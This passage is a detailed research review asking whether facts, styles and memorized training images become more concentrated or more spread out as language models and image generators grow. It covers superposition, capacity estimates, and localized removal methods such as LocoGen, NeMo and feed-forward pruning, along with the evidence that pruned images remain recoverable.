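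| Hong and colleagues, PSS | 0.5 to 14 billion (Qwen1.5), 2 and 9 billion (Gemma 2) | Causal, with very large budgets | Not measured | More concentrated, unless the trend comes from robustness |
| Da and colleagues, fine-tuning | 60 million to 11 billion | None of the three directly, since it measures changes in weights | Not measured | More concentrated |

The trend towards concentration is clearest for reading information out of a model. It is also stronger when measured as a share of neurons than as a count, partly because the total number of neurons grows so quickly. The only causal result measured by count suggests greater spread, but it comes from a neuron for an entire language rather than from a specific fact.

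None of these studies follows the same facts through several model sizes and identifies the neurons that each model needs to recall them. Researchers could do this with the Pythia family, using only facts that every model completes correctly under several wordings. For each fact, they could then look for the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce the answer and the smallest set whose removal stops the model from producing it under any of those wordings.

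The second search matters more for deletion and is much harder, because it has to find every backup. Researchers would also need to control for general damage and self-repair, and report results as both a count and a share.

Whether facts are harder to edit at specific locations in larger models is a separate question. The ROME editing method gave similar results in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, but an edit can succeed without removing the original fact. A more useful test for safety would be to remove the same facts from models of different sizes, then measure how much other knowledge each model loses and how easily the facts come back.

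The size-controlled comparisons in the table also stop at 14 billion parameters, and Hong and colleagues say limited computing hardware kept them from testing larger models. The largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters. Cammarata's audit includes models of that size, but it examines what their neurons do, not how many neurons a fact requires. Extending a trend from 14 billion parameters to several trillion assumes that it continues in models more than 100 times larger than any in which the studies in the table measured it.

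## Why would size push knowledge in both directions?

A larger language model usually has more neurons in each layer, more layers and more stored facts. More neurons can reduce the need for facts to share them, which concentrates knowledge. They can also let a model divide one concept among several neurons or keep backup copies, which spreads knowledge out. Researchers disagree about how often unrelated facts share neurons, and therefore about how much difference extra neurons make.

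### More room and less interference

If a model stores facts along overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, reading one fact also picks up a little of the others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, write the result of reading fact i as

rᵢ = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vᵢ · vⱼ

Here vᵢ is the direction for fact i. The product vᵢ · vᵢ is the signal, and the sum is interference from other facts. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d.

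Only some of the other facts are active at any moment. If k of them are active at equal strength, their combined interference is typically about √(k/d). With 64 active facts and 1,024 dimensions, that is 0.25, compared with a signal of 1. Widening the model to 4,096 dimensions halves the interference to 0.125. But if the wider model has 256 competing facts active instead of 64, the interference is 0.25 again. Widening a model therefore reduces interference only if the width grows faster than the number of active competing facts.

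Width also grows slowly compared with parameter count. Smith and colleagues cite measurements from several model families in which parameter count rose roughly as width to the power 2.52. At that rate, a model with 100 times as many parameters is about six times as wide, and the typical overlap between two directions falls by a factor of only 2.5.

Lower interference makes facts easier to tell apart, but each fact could still use many neurons. The reason to expect knowledge to become more concentrated comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data. Gurnee and colleagues note that in these networks, the most common and important features tend to have their own dimensions, while rarer ones share. In a larger network, more features could have a dimension to themselves.

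### Which facts get their own neurons?

According to the quantization hypothesis, models learn features in a natural order, beginning with those that most reduce prediction error, and larger models get further through that order. Gurnee and colleagues use this idea to explain why size affected their probes unevenly. Even small models need parts of speech and common compound words, so their representation changed little with size. Many facts about people come later in the order, and single neurons represent them only in large enough models.

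Smith and colleagues offer some numerical support. They estimated that the frequency of scholarly concepts falls with rank k as 1/k^1.23, and an earlier study found an exponent of about 1.24 for the units of knowledge a Pythia model had learned. The match is suggestive, but the exponent for scholarly concepts depends heavily on which concepts one counts, varying from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in niche topics.

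### One feature becomes several

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the opposite effect with words in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of them. A larger model might have separate neurons for different uses of capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

Suppose that abbreviations make up 50% of these words, constants 30% and shouting 20%, and that each neuron fires on every word of its own kind and on nothing else. In the small model, a one-neuron probe for capitals gets an F1 score of 1. In the large model, the best single neuron detects only half of the capitalized words, so the score falls to 0.67. Two neurons reach 0.89, and all three are needed for 1. The broad feature has spread from one neuron to three, but "Python constant" now has a neuron of its own. Whether knowledge became more or less concentrated depends on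 which of these features the researcher looks for.

A feature split in this way can look like superposition, because in both cases a probe needs several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. If a model has divided "athlete" by sport, usually only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. Under superposition, several would fire together and the model would need their combined activity.

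### Copies and parallel routes

A larger model may also have room to store a fact more than once, which would make the fact easier to recover despite interference. If two copies pick up independent interference of equal strength, adding them doubles the signal but raises the typical interference by a factor of only about 1.4. But each copy takes up room that another fact could have used, so the copies would probably be mainly of common facts.

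Extra layers add possible routes to an answer. If recall needs one layer to retrieve the fact and a later layer to pass it on, a model with 16 layers has 120 possible pairs, and a model with 32 layers has 496. Most of these pairs probably do nothing for any given fact, but Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers, which shows that models do use more than one route.

These forces can make the share of neurons fall while the number rises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stop their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models (models that use all their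 parameters on every token), by 1.4 to 6.1 times over narrower ranges of size. These neurons do everything the model needs for a token, from grammar to recall, so the number used for a single fact could have stayed the same even as the total rose.

### How many facts fit?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. Models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training.

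A fact with n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date takes 16.0 bits (67,200 possibilities), a birth city 7.6 (200), a university 8.2 (300), a major 6.6 (100), an employer 8.0 (263) and a pronoun 1.0 (2). The city where the person works follows from the employer, so it adds no bits. One person's record takes about 48 bits, excluding the name.

The table shows how many such records would fit in models with one billion and 100 billion parameters.

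| Condition | Bits per parameter | Records in 1 billion parameters | Records in 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model saw each fact 1,000 times | 2 | 42 million | 4.2 billion |
| Model saw each fact 100 times | 1 | 21 million | 2.1 billion |
| Model saw each fact 1,000 times, then researchers compressed each parameter to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million | 1.5 billion |

Real models probably hold far fewer records, because their training data include a lot of text with little useful knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With that reduction, the smaller model would have room for only about one million records.

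At 2 bits per parameter, a 48-bit record uses the capacity of 24 parameters, but it may be spread across more than 24. Suppose a model has two parameters and must store two facts as the numbers x and y. It could store x in one parameter and y in the other, or it could store x + y in one and x − y in the other. Both arrangements hold the same information, but changing one parameter alters only one fact in the first arrangement and both facts in the second.

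A model's capacity limits how much it can store, but we can't infer from it where any fact is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached nearly the same capacity even without feed-forward layers, where most researchers look for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the high density of stored knowledge that models must store it compactly across all layers. Their conclusion is about the facts as a whole, so any one fact could still be in a single layer.

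### Recall grows with the logarithm of size

Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but scores on factual tests grow much more slowly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that better training methods don't pack rare facts into fewer parameters.

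Li's explanation is that a model stores facts down to some level of rarity, and a larger model stores rarer facts. If each level of rarity needed ten times as many parameters as the last, every tenfold increase in size would increase the model's capacity tenfold but add only another seventh of the questions to those it can answer.

Smith and colleagues explain a similar pattern through interference. They asked 16 dense models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics, then checked how accurate the references were. Their formula is

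quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The Greek letters inside the brackets are constants that they fitted to the data. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation across all 16 models.

In their interpretation, a fact's signal is stronger when the training data mentions it often, a larger model has less interference, and the model recalls the fact when the signal is strong enough. They acknowledge that the data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Li's explanation produces a similar curve without interference, so we can't tell from the growth of recall whether facts share neurons.

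### The dispute over superposition

The theoretical case for superposition depends on features being rare. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 1% of inputs, and a network has room for only one. If it ignores one, it will make mistakes on 1% of inputs. If both share the space, they collide only when they occur together, in one input in 10,000. A contributor to the forum discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that, with enough training on a complex problem, a network that didn't use superposition at all would be inefficient. This is a good reason to expect superposition, but it doesn't prove that large models rely on it.

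The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the car-and-dog circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread both examples. According to the Chinese press account *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the first neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of flame, and the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Cammarata also found no later neurons that used the combination of dog neurons supposedly encoding the car.

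Cammarata proposes that most neurons that appear to have several functions result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

The main new evidence is a set of retrained vision models. Cammarata improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained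 the network. All ten neurons were still interpretable but covered more, and one combined detectors for curves at ten different angles.

These observations are about particular vision models and depend on someone judging what is legible. The evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the broader theory a working hypothesis.

Defenders of superposition can point to Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons, because the unrelated word pairs that make them fire are hard to explain as gradual growth from one idea. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, a pattern that theorists associate with superposition. Each account could therefore be right about different layers. However, the "social security" experiment showed only that the neurons' summed activity identifies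 the phrase, and later layers may not use that sum.

An image classifier may also be a poor test because it has to distinguish far fewer things than a language model that stores millions of facts, and a network with enough room for its features wouldn't need superposition. Cammarata's ten-neuron test partly addresses this problem by limiting the available room, but a network can merge curves at different angles into one useful category much more easily than it can merge unrelated facts.

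Another objection is that a broad enough description can make almost any mixture look like one concept. A description is more convincing if it predicts what a neuron will do on new inputs. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions of language-model neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, however, which makes the test fairly easy. They also accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

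Part of the apparent order may come from how some models sort their inputs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few groups of neurons. In two of these models, inneratom-ai found that sorting tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the models' own sorting did. They haven't yet tested this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

### What would happen to one fact?

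The table applies the two accounts to the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| In a small model | The fact shares neurons with unrelated facts, such as a football result | The fact shares neurons with related facts, such as the locations of other towers |
| As the model grows | Fewer facts share those neurons, if room grows faster than the number of facts | The neurons become more specific, until some respond mainly to the Space Needle |
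| Effect of ablating the neurons | Scattered errors on unrelated subjects, fewer in larger models | Errors about similar landmarks, over a narrower range in larger models |

Both accounts allow neurons to become more specific as models grow, so finding that a large model's neurons are specific doesn't show which account is right. Neither account determines how many neurons a fact needs, because a model could store several copies of it in either case.

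Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by training language models of several widths on the same text. The text would include invented facts, some related to one another and some not, all repeated equally often. In each model, the researchers would find the neurons that one fact depends on, ablate them, and test the other facts. If accuracy on the chosen fact fell by 60 percentage points, a fall of 20 points on related facts and 2 on unrelated ones would favor recursive generalization, while a fall of 8 points on both would favor superposition. Ablating the same number of random neurons would show how much of the loss came from general damage, and repeating the test at different depths would show whether early layers behave differently.

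The narrowest models would be the most informative, because the accounts differ most when a model has few neurons. The researchers would also have to allow for self-repair, which could hide some of the damage from ablation. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons have one main job by labeling what neurons respond to. Labels could show whether a neuron's jobs look related, but only ablation would show which facts the model loses when that neuron is removed.

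## Is knowledge harder to locate in larger image generators?

People have legal and safety reasons to remove knowledge from image generators. An artist may want a model to stop imitating their style, and someone whose photograph was in the training data may want the model to stop reproducing it. Researchers have therefore tried to find where these models store concepts, such as styles, objects and facts, and where they store individual training images. They began both searches in early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators with public weights. They have since searched much larger models for concepts, but mostly not for training images.

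### Tracing a style through early Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", which removed the style from the image. They then restored one layer at a time to its normal activations at every denoising step, and counted the layer as causal if the style came back.

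Image generation has no single right answer whose probability researchers can track, so they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The CLIP-Score measures how similar CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption are. People judged a small set of images to decide how high the score had to be.

Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colors and actions. The denoiser in these models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its representation of the image and then expands it. Each attribute had causal layers in many parts of the U-Net, and the layers differed between attributes. For example, restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style but not an object, a color or an action. In the text encoder, only the state in the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name could restore the prompt's meaning, and this was true for all four attributes.

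This location also predicted where an edit would work, which tracing has mostly failed to do for individual facts in language models. Basu and colleagues rewrote one matrix in the text encoder so that the encoder treated "Van Gogh" as an ordinary painting. The edit succeeded in the first self-attention layer and failed in the other 11. When they used the same method to update the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the images' similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

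However, much of what the model knows about Van Gogh's brushwork is presumably in the denoiser, which this edit leaves unchanged.

### A different test for newer models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on two newer, larger models, Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) and DeepFloyd. Neither had a single causal state in its text encoder. About 5% of the layers in SD-XL's denoiser were causal, and no layer in DeepFloyd's denoiser had a strong effect.

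The text encoders also changed as the models grew, so this result does not show that larger size spread the knowledge out. The earlier models use one CLIP encoder, SD-XL combines two, and DeepFloyd uses the T5 language model. Basu and colleagues concluded that a single causal state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

They then developed a method called LocoGen, which looks for the cross-attention layers through which an attribute enters the image. For Van Gogh's style it works as follows:

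1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the style, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. They choose a few adjacent cross-attention layers and give them the neutral prompt. All the other layers receive the original prompt.
3. They generate images and measure how well these match the original prompt. A low CLIP-Score suggests that the style has disappeared.
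4. They repeat this for every group of adjacent layers of that size and keep the group with the largest effect.
5. They look for the smallest group size that lowers the score past a chosen threshold.

For facts, they give the selected layers the correct answer instead of a neutral prompt and look for the highest match with that answer.

LocoGen tests only groups of adjacent layers, which makes the search practical. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers form 68 groups of three adjacent layers but 54,740 possible sets of three. However, if two distant layers controlled a style together, LocoGen would overestimate the number of layers needed.

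The table shows the group sizes that Basu and colleagues found, with the shares calculated from their counts.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers that control style | Layers that control objects | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 2 (12.5%) | One CLIP model |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 (18.8%) | 3 (18.8%) | A different CLIP model |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3 (4.3%) | 5 (7.1%) | Two CLIP models |

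SD-XL's denoiser has about three times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Three layers control style in SD-XL, compared with two in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the share of layers that control style is about two thirds lower. Knowledge of style is therefore slightly more spread out in SD-XL by number of layers but much more concentrated by share. Language models showed the same split.

### How much weight can these counts bear?

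Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar denoisers and similar amounts of training data, but different text encoders. The group size for style still rose from two layers in version 1.5 to three in version 2.1, the same increase as between version 1.5 and SD-XL. (One passage in the paper gives two layers for style in version 2.1, but the appendix and the results plot give three.) If a new text encoder can add a layer by itself, the extra layer in SD-XL may not be due to size.

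Basu and colleagues also didn't search each model independently. They found the best group size for Stable Diffusion 1.5, calculated its share of the layers, and searched near that share in the other models. The paper also gives conflicting figures for facts in SD-XL, with three layers in the text and five in a plot.

"Control" can also mean a fairly weak effect. Five people compared 132 pairs of images and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues counted any rating above 1 as a success, which gave a success rate of 92.6%. For styles, 64% of ratings were 3 or higher and only 14% were 5. For facts, the figures were 96% and 59%.

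The effect was also weaker in SD-XL, where 70% of ratings were 3 or higher, compared with 82% for Stable Diffusion 1. If the researchers had required the same visible change in both models, SD-XL might have needed more layers than the table shows.

In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. Van Gogh's style entered at layer 12 and Monet's at layer 16, while the US president entered at layer 12 and the British monarch at layer 6. So researchers can locate a particular style in DeepFloyd, but not one set of layers that controls style in general.

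DeepFloyd also shows that finding a control point doesn't guarantee a successful edit. The researchers' editing method, LocoEdit, changes the matrices that read the prompt in the layers LocoGen has found. For each matrix, it finds the new version W that minimizes

‖X_style W − X_plain W₀‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, X_style contains the text vectors for the style's name, and X_plain contains those for the neutral wording. The first term makes the layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it used to respond to "a painting". The second term limits how far the matrix moves from W₀, and λ sets how strongly.

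LocoEdit worked on the Stable Diffusion models, although it weakened styles less in SD-XL and version 2.1 than in version 1.5. On DeepFloyd it produced images that made no sense. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepFloyd uses a T5 text encoder, while the Stable Diffusion models use CLIP. In a CLIP encoder, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of a name contains most of what the model needs. In T5, information flows in both directions and reaches other tokens too, so changing how the model treats one token isn't enough.

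### Why tracing and LocoGen disagree

The two methods' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 seem to conflict. In 2023, Basu and colleagues found that cross-attention layers mostly weren't causal and that knowledge was spread across the U-Net. A year later, LocoGen traced a style to two cross-attention layers in the same model.

Tracing tests whether restoring one layer can bring the style back when the rest of the model has received a corrupted prompt, whereas LocoGen tests whether the style survives when its name is withheld from a few layers. Suppose two cross-attention layers pass the style to the U-Net and ten later layers help to draw it. Restoring any of those ten might bring the style back, because the restored activations already contain part of a Van Gogh painting. Withholding the name from the two cross-attention layers would remove the style, even though most of the knowledge of how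 to paint it is elsewhere.

LocoGen therefore finds where a request enters the denoiser, as Staniszewski and colleagues' experiment did for the words in an image.

Basu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons in the layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 50 to 100 of 1,280 neurons removed artists' styles, but image quality fell as they switched off more. They suggest that these neurons also hold information about other visual attributes.

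### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators have replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Zarei and colleagues studied three of them: PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, FLUX, which has 57, and SANA, which has 10. They ranked each model's blocks with the method they used for painters' styles, which measures how much a text token j contributes to an image position i:

cᵢⱼ = ‖Σₕ aₕ(i, j) vₕ(j) Wₕ‖

The sum runs over the block's attention heads. In each head, a is how much the image position attends to the token, v is the information the token supplies, and W is the matrix that writes the result into the image representation. A block scores high if the image attends to "Batman" and takes a lot of information from it.

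The results depended on the kind of knowledge. In FLUX, withholding the name from only two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened depictions of copyrighted characters. Knowledge of celebrities and famous places was also fairly concentrated, but knowledge of animals was much more spread out. This may be because a character has a single name and a standard appearance, while an animal shares its shape, fur and surroundings with many others. The model might still draw something like a panther if most blocks receive the word "panther" or if the rest of the prompt suggests one.

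The number of blocks needed for an artist's style varied within a single model, as the earlier comparison of Picasso and Van Gogh in PixArt-α showed. To look for an explanation, Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by this number. Simple, abstract styles tended to need few blocks, and detailed or textured ones needed more. This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the pattern and then checked it against example images. If the pattern holds, a concept's visual complexity can affect localization even when model size stays the same.

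The ranking doesn't always find the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared it with a search through every group of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The full search lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the ranking, but took about 28 times as long. A more thorough search might therefore make the same knowledge look more concentrated.

These locations were useful for editing. When the researchers fine-tuned PixArt-α to remove 30 artists' styles, changing five blocks removed the styles about as well as changing the whole model, and did less harm to other styles and to image quality. But their tests used prompts that named the artist, so they wouldn't show whether other inputs could still produce the style.

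Comparing the three models doesn't isolate the effect of size. FLUX has about 12 billion parameters and PixArt-α about 0.6 billion, but they also differ in their text encoders, their training data and how they use the prompt to generate the image. Results also vary so much between categories in FLUX and between artists in PixArt-α that a comparison of sizes would have to use exactly the same concepts in every model.

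### Generators that work from coarse to fine

Some recent generators, called visual autoregressive models, first predict a very coarse version of the image and then add detail at a series of finer scales, rather than removing noise step by step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, looked for concepts in two such generators, Infinity-8B and HunyuanImage-3.0. They scored every combination of layer, scale and image position by how much information it took from the words for the concept.

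They then fine-tuned Infinity-8B to stop producing nudity, limiting the training to the highest-scoring combinations. The table shows the results for 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. FID measures how much a model's images for ordinary prompts differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The last column uses CLIP to measure how well the images match ordinary prompts, so higher is better.

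| Combinations included in training | Detections of nudity | FID | Match with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| Top 1% | 118 | 29.42 | 31.38 |
| Top 3% | 88 | 29.68 | 31.24 |
| Top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| Top 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 29.88 |
| All | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |

Training on the top 1% removed 44% of the detections. Training on the top 5% removed 64%, and training on the top 10% removed 72% but did much more damage to ordinary images than the top 5% did. The concept is concentrated but has no clear boundary. Jiang and colleagues chose 5% as the best compromise, which left more than a third of the detections.

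The percentages are shares of combinations, not of weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every image position, so 5% of the combinations could involve far more than 5% of the weights. The first two of the ten scales contained 94.7% of the signal, so the model apparently determines the concept while the image is still very coarse.

Jiang and colleagues used the 5% budget for both HunyuanImage-3.0 and the much smaller Infinity-8B. Fine-tuning left 17% of the nudity detections in HunyuanImage-3.0 and 36% in Infinity-8B. For violence, it left 28% in HunyuanImage-3.0 and 24% in Infinity-8B. The models also differ in design, and these results give no consistent sign that the larger one is harder or easier to edit.

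Processing appears to be more widely distributed in at least one video generator. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports an experiment that added noise to each of the 30 blocks of WAN-1.3B, a video model, and measured the effect on a signal of whether the scene was physically plausible. Noise in the early blocks had the largest effect, but noise in the middle and late blocks also affected the signal. In CogVideoX-2B, the effect was more concentrated in the first few blocks. Physical plausibility depends on everything in a scene, so it may be spread out for reasons that don't apply to a style or a character.

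### Small sets of neurons for memorized images

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call verbatim memorization. In template memorization, the model copies only part of an image, such as its background or layout. A memorized image is much more specific than a style, so it might seem more likely to be stored in a small part of the model.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for neurons responsible for memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, NeMo, finds neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to the memorized prompt. It switches off more and more of them until the model no longer shows signs of memorization. It then switches them back on one at a time and identifies as responsible only those that must stay off to prevent the copying.

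For verbatim memorization, the median was four neurons per prompt, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Template memorization had a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of those prompts involved 50 or more. Without the last step of the search, the medians were 26.5 neurons for verbatim memorization and 674.5 for template memorization.

Hintersdorf and colleagues compared the NeMo neurons with random ones from the same layers. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median similarity between the generated image and the training image was 0.83 in the original model. Switching off random neurons reduced it to 0.80, while switching off the NeMo neurons reduced it to 0.09. The NeMo neurons therefore had a causal role in reproducing the training image when the model received the original prompt.

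It is less clear that these neurons stored the images. Two neurons in the first layer were involved in 17% of the verbatim cases, and one of them was linked to several podcast covers. A single neuron is unlikely to contain the details of several covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net carry out.

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) looked for memorized images in the feed-forward layers instead. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, then compared its score for memorized prompts with its score for an empty prompt. Setting about 1% of the weights in these layers to zero greatly reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little effect on ordinary images. They found similar results in Stable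 Diffusion 2.0.

Chavhan and colleagues selected much the same weights whichever group of memorized prompts they used, so pruning based on ten prompts also reduced copying for prompts outside that group. They interpret this as evidence that memorized images share a small region of the model. But if different images lead to the same weights, those weights probably support copying in general, and the details that distinguish one image from another must be at least partly elsewhere.

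In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the prompt. For memorized images, a few heads in the early layers changed far more than the others. Suppressing the three most affected heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three least affected had almost no effect.

Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect. That isn't surprising, because each layer tested has eight heads, so a random three will include about one of the top three on average. The "few" heads are also more than a third of each layer.

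By 2026, researchers had traced memorized images to cross-attention neurons, feed-forward weights and attention heads. All three could be parts of one route from the prompt to the image, and interrupting a route at any point can stop the model from copying a memorized image.

### Images that survived the pruning

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning had removed the images or only stopped the original prompts from producing them. The team, which included NeMo's two lead authors, gave the pruned models other inputs, which someone with access to the weights could construct but an ordinary user couldn't type. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 for similarity.

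| Model | Treatment | Reproducible with original prompts | Reproducible with other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 98% | |
| | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| | Feed-forward pruning | 0% | 72% |
| | Whole-model fine-tuning | | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 100% | |
| | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| | Feed-forward pruning | 0% | 53% |
| | Whole-model fine-tuning | | 6% |

After NeMo, the model could still generate nearly every memorized image. Feed-forward pruning removed more of them, but the model could still generate most. Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% removed the memorized images but substantially damaged the model's other images.

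The images that came back after pruning must have depended on information still in the weights, not just on the model decoding images contained in the new inputs. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this by running the same test on training images that the model had not memorized. The test reproduced at most 2% of them, and reliably forcing the model to produce such an image took more than ten times as much work.

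### Does that mean the images have no location?

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorization isn't local, and they give further evidence for this. They found 100 inputs that were not close to one another but all produced the same memorized image. These inputs also caused very different activations inside the model, about as different as those for prompts that produce different memorized images.

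Third, the pruning methods selected different weights depending on the input. The researchers measured agreement as the number of weights two selections share, divided by the number in either. For example, if two selections of 100 weights have 75 in common, the agreement is 75/125, or 0.6. For feed-forward pruning, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's agreement was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the calculation counted those as perfect agreement. Most of the neurons it did select were in the first layer, where agreement was lowest.

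For both methods, the selections for two inputs that produced the same image overlapped about as much as the selections for two prompts for different images. This helps reconcile the result with the high overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found. Their method may select many of the same weights for any memorized image, and the weights that differ don't reliably identify a particular image.

There is strong evidence that these methods didn't find everything an image depends on, but weaker evidence that no small location exists. Many inputs could reach the same stored information by different routes, a form of degeneracy, and a search that starts from unusual activations might find only the routes. Kowalczuk and colleagues found varied activations throughout the U-Net, which makes a single shared location less likely. But activations also carry information about the input, so they could differ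 even if the model used some of the same weights each time.

Fine-tuning the whole model worked much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to respond to the new inputs with images that resembled the memorized ones but weren't copies, and also trained it on ordinary images to preserve its abilities. Afterward, only one image, which had appeared many times in the training data, could still be reproduced. Image quality didn't suffer, and FID improved slightly from 14.44 to 13.61.

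They see this as support for changing the whole model. However, the fine-tuned model differed from the pruned ones in two ways. The researchers could change all its weights, and they trained it against many inputs for each image, while NeMo and feed-forward pruning used only the original prompts. Training against more inputs could explain much of the improvement.

In their other tests, two methods for removing concepts, which also started from the prompts, left at least 97% of the images reproducible. SISS, a fine-tuning method for removing individual images, left 39%. Training small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the full weights also failed. This suggests that the amount or kind of change matters. However, LoRA limits how complex an update is, but not necessarily where it is made, since developers can add the matrices throughout a model.

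A fairer test of location would use the same training and inputs as whole-model fine-tuning but allow changes only in a small region. If that removed the images as effectively as whole-model fine-tuning did, the images could still have a small location that the earlier methods missed. If it failed for every small region, the case against localization would be much stronger.

It is also unclear whether concepts are easier to remove from a small region or just haven't been tested as rigorously. Localized fine-tuning removed styles and nudity about as well as whole-model fine-tuning, or better, but researchers measured this with ordinary prompts, and NeMo looked successful under those too.

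### Why larger models are hard to compare

None of the work on memorized images shows an effect of scale. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, whose denoisers are about the same size. They say version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts. Developers of newer models have removed more duplicate images from their training data, which reduces memorization and leaves researchers with fewer examples.

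*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 on the 500 prompts that researchers use for version 1.4. Only 39 gave a similarity above 0.3, a much looser standard than the 0.7 that Kowalczuk and colleagues required. But those prompts came from a search for images that early models had memorized. Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized different images, so the result doesn't show how much it has memorized overall, or where in the model.

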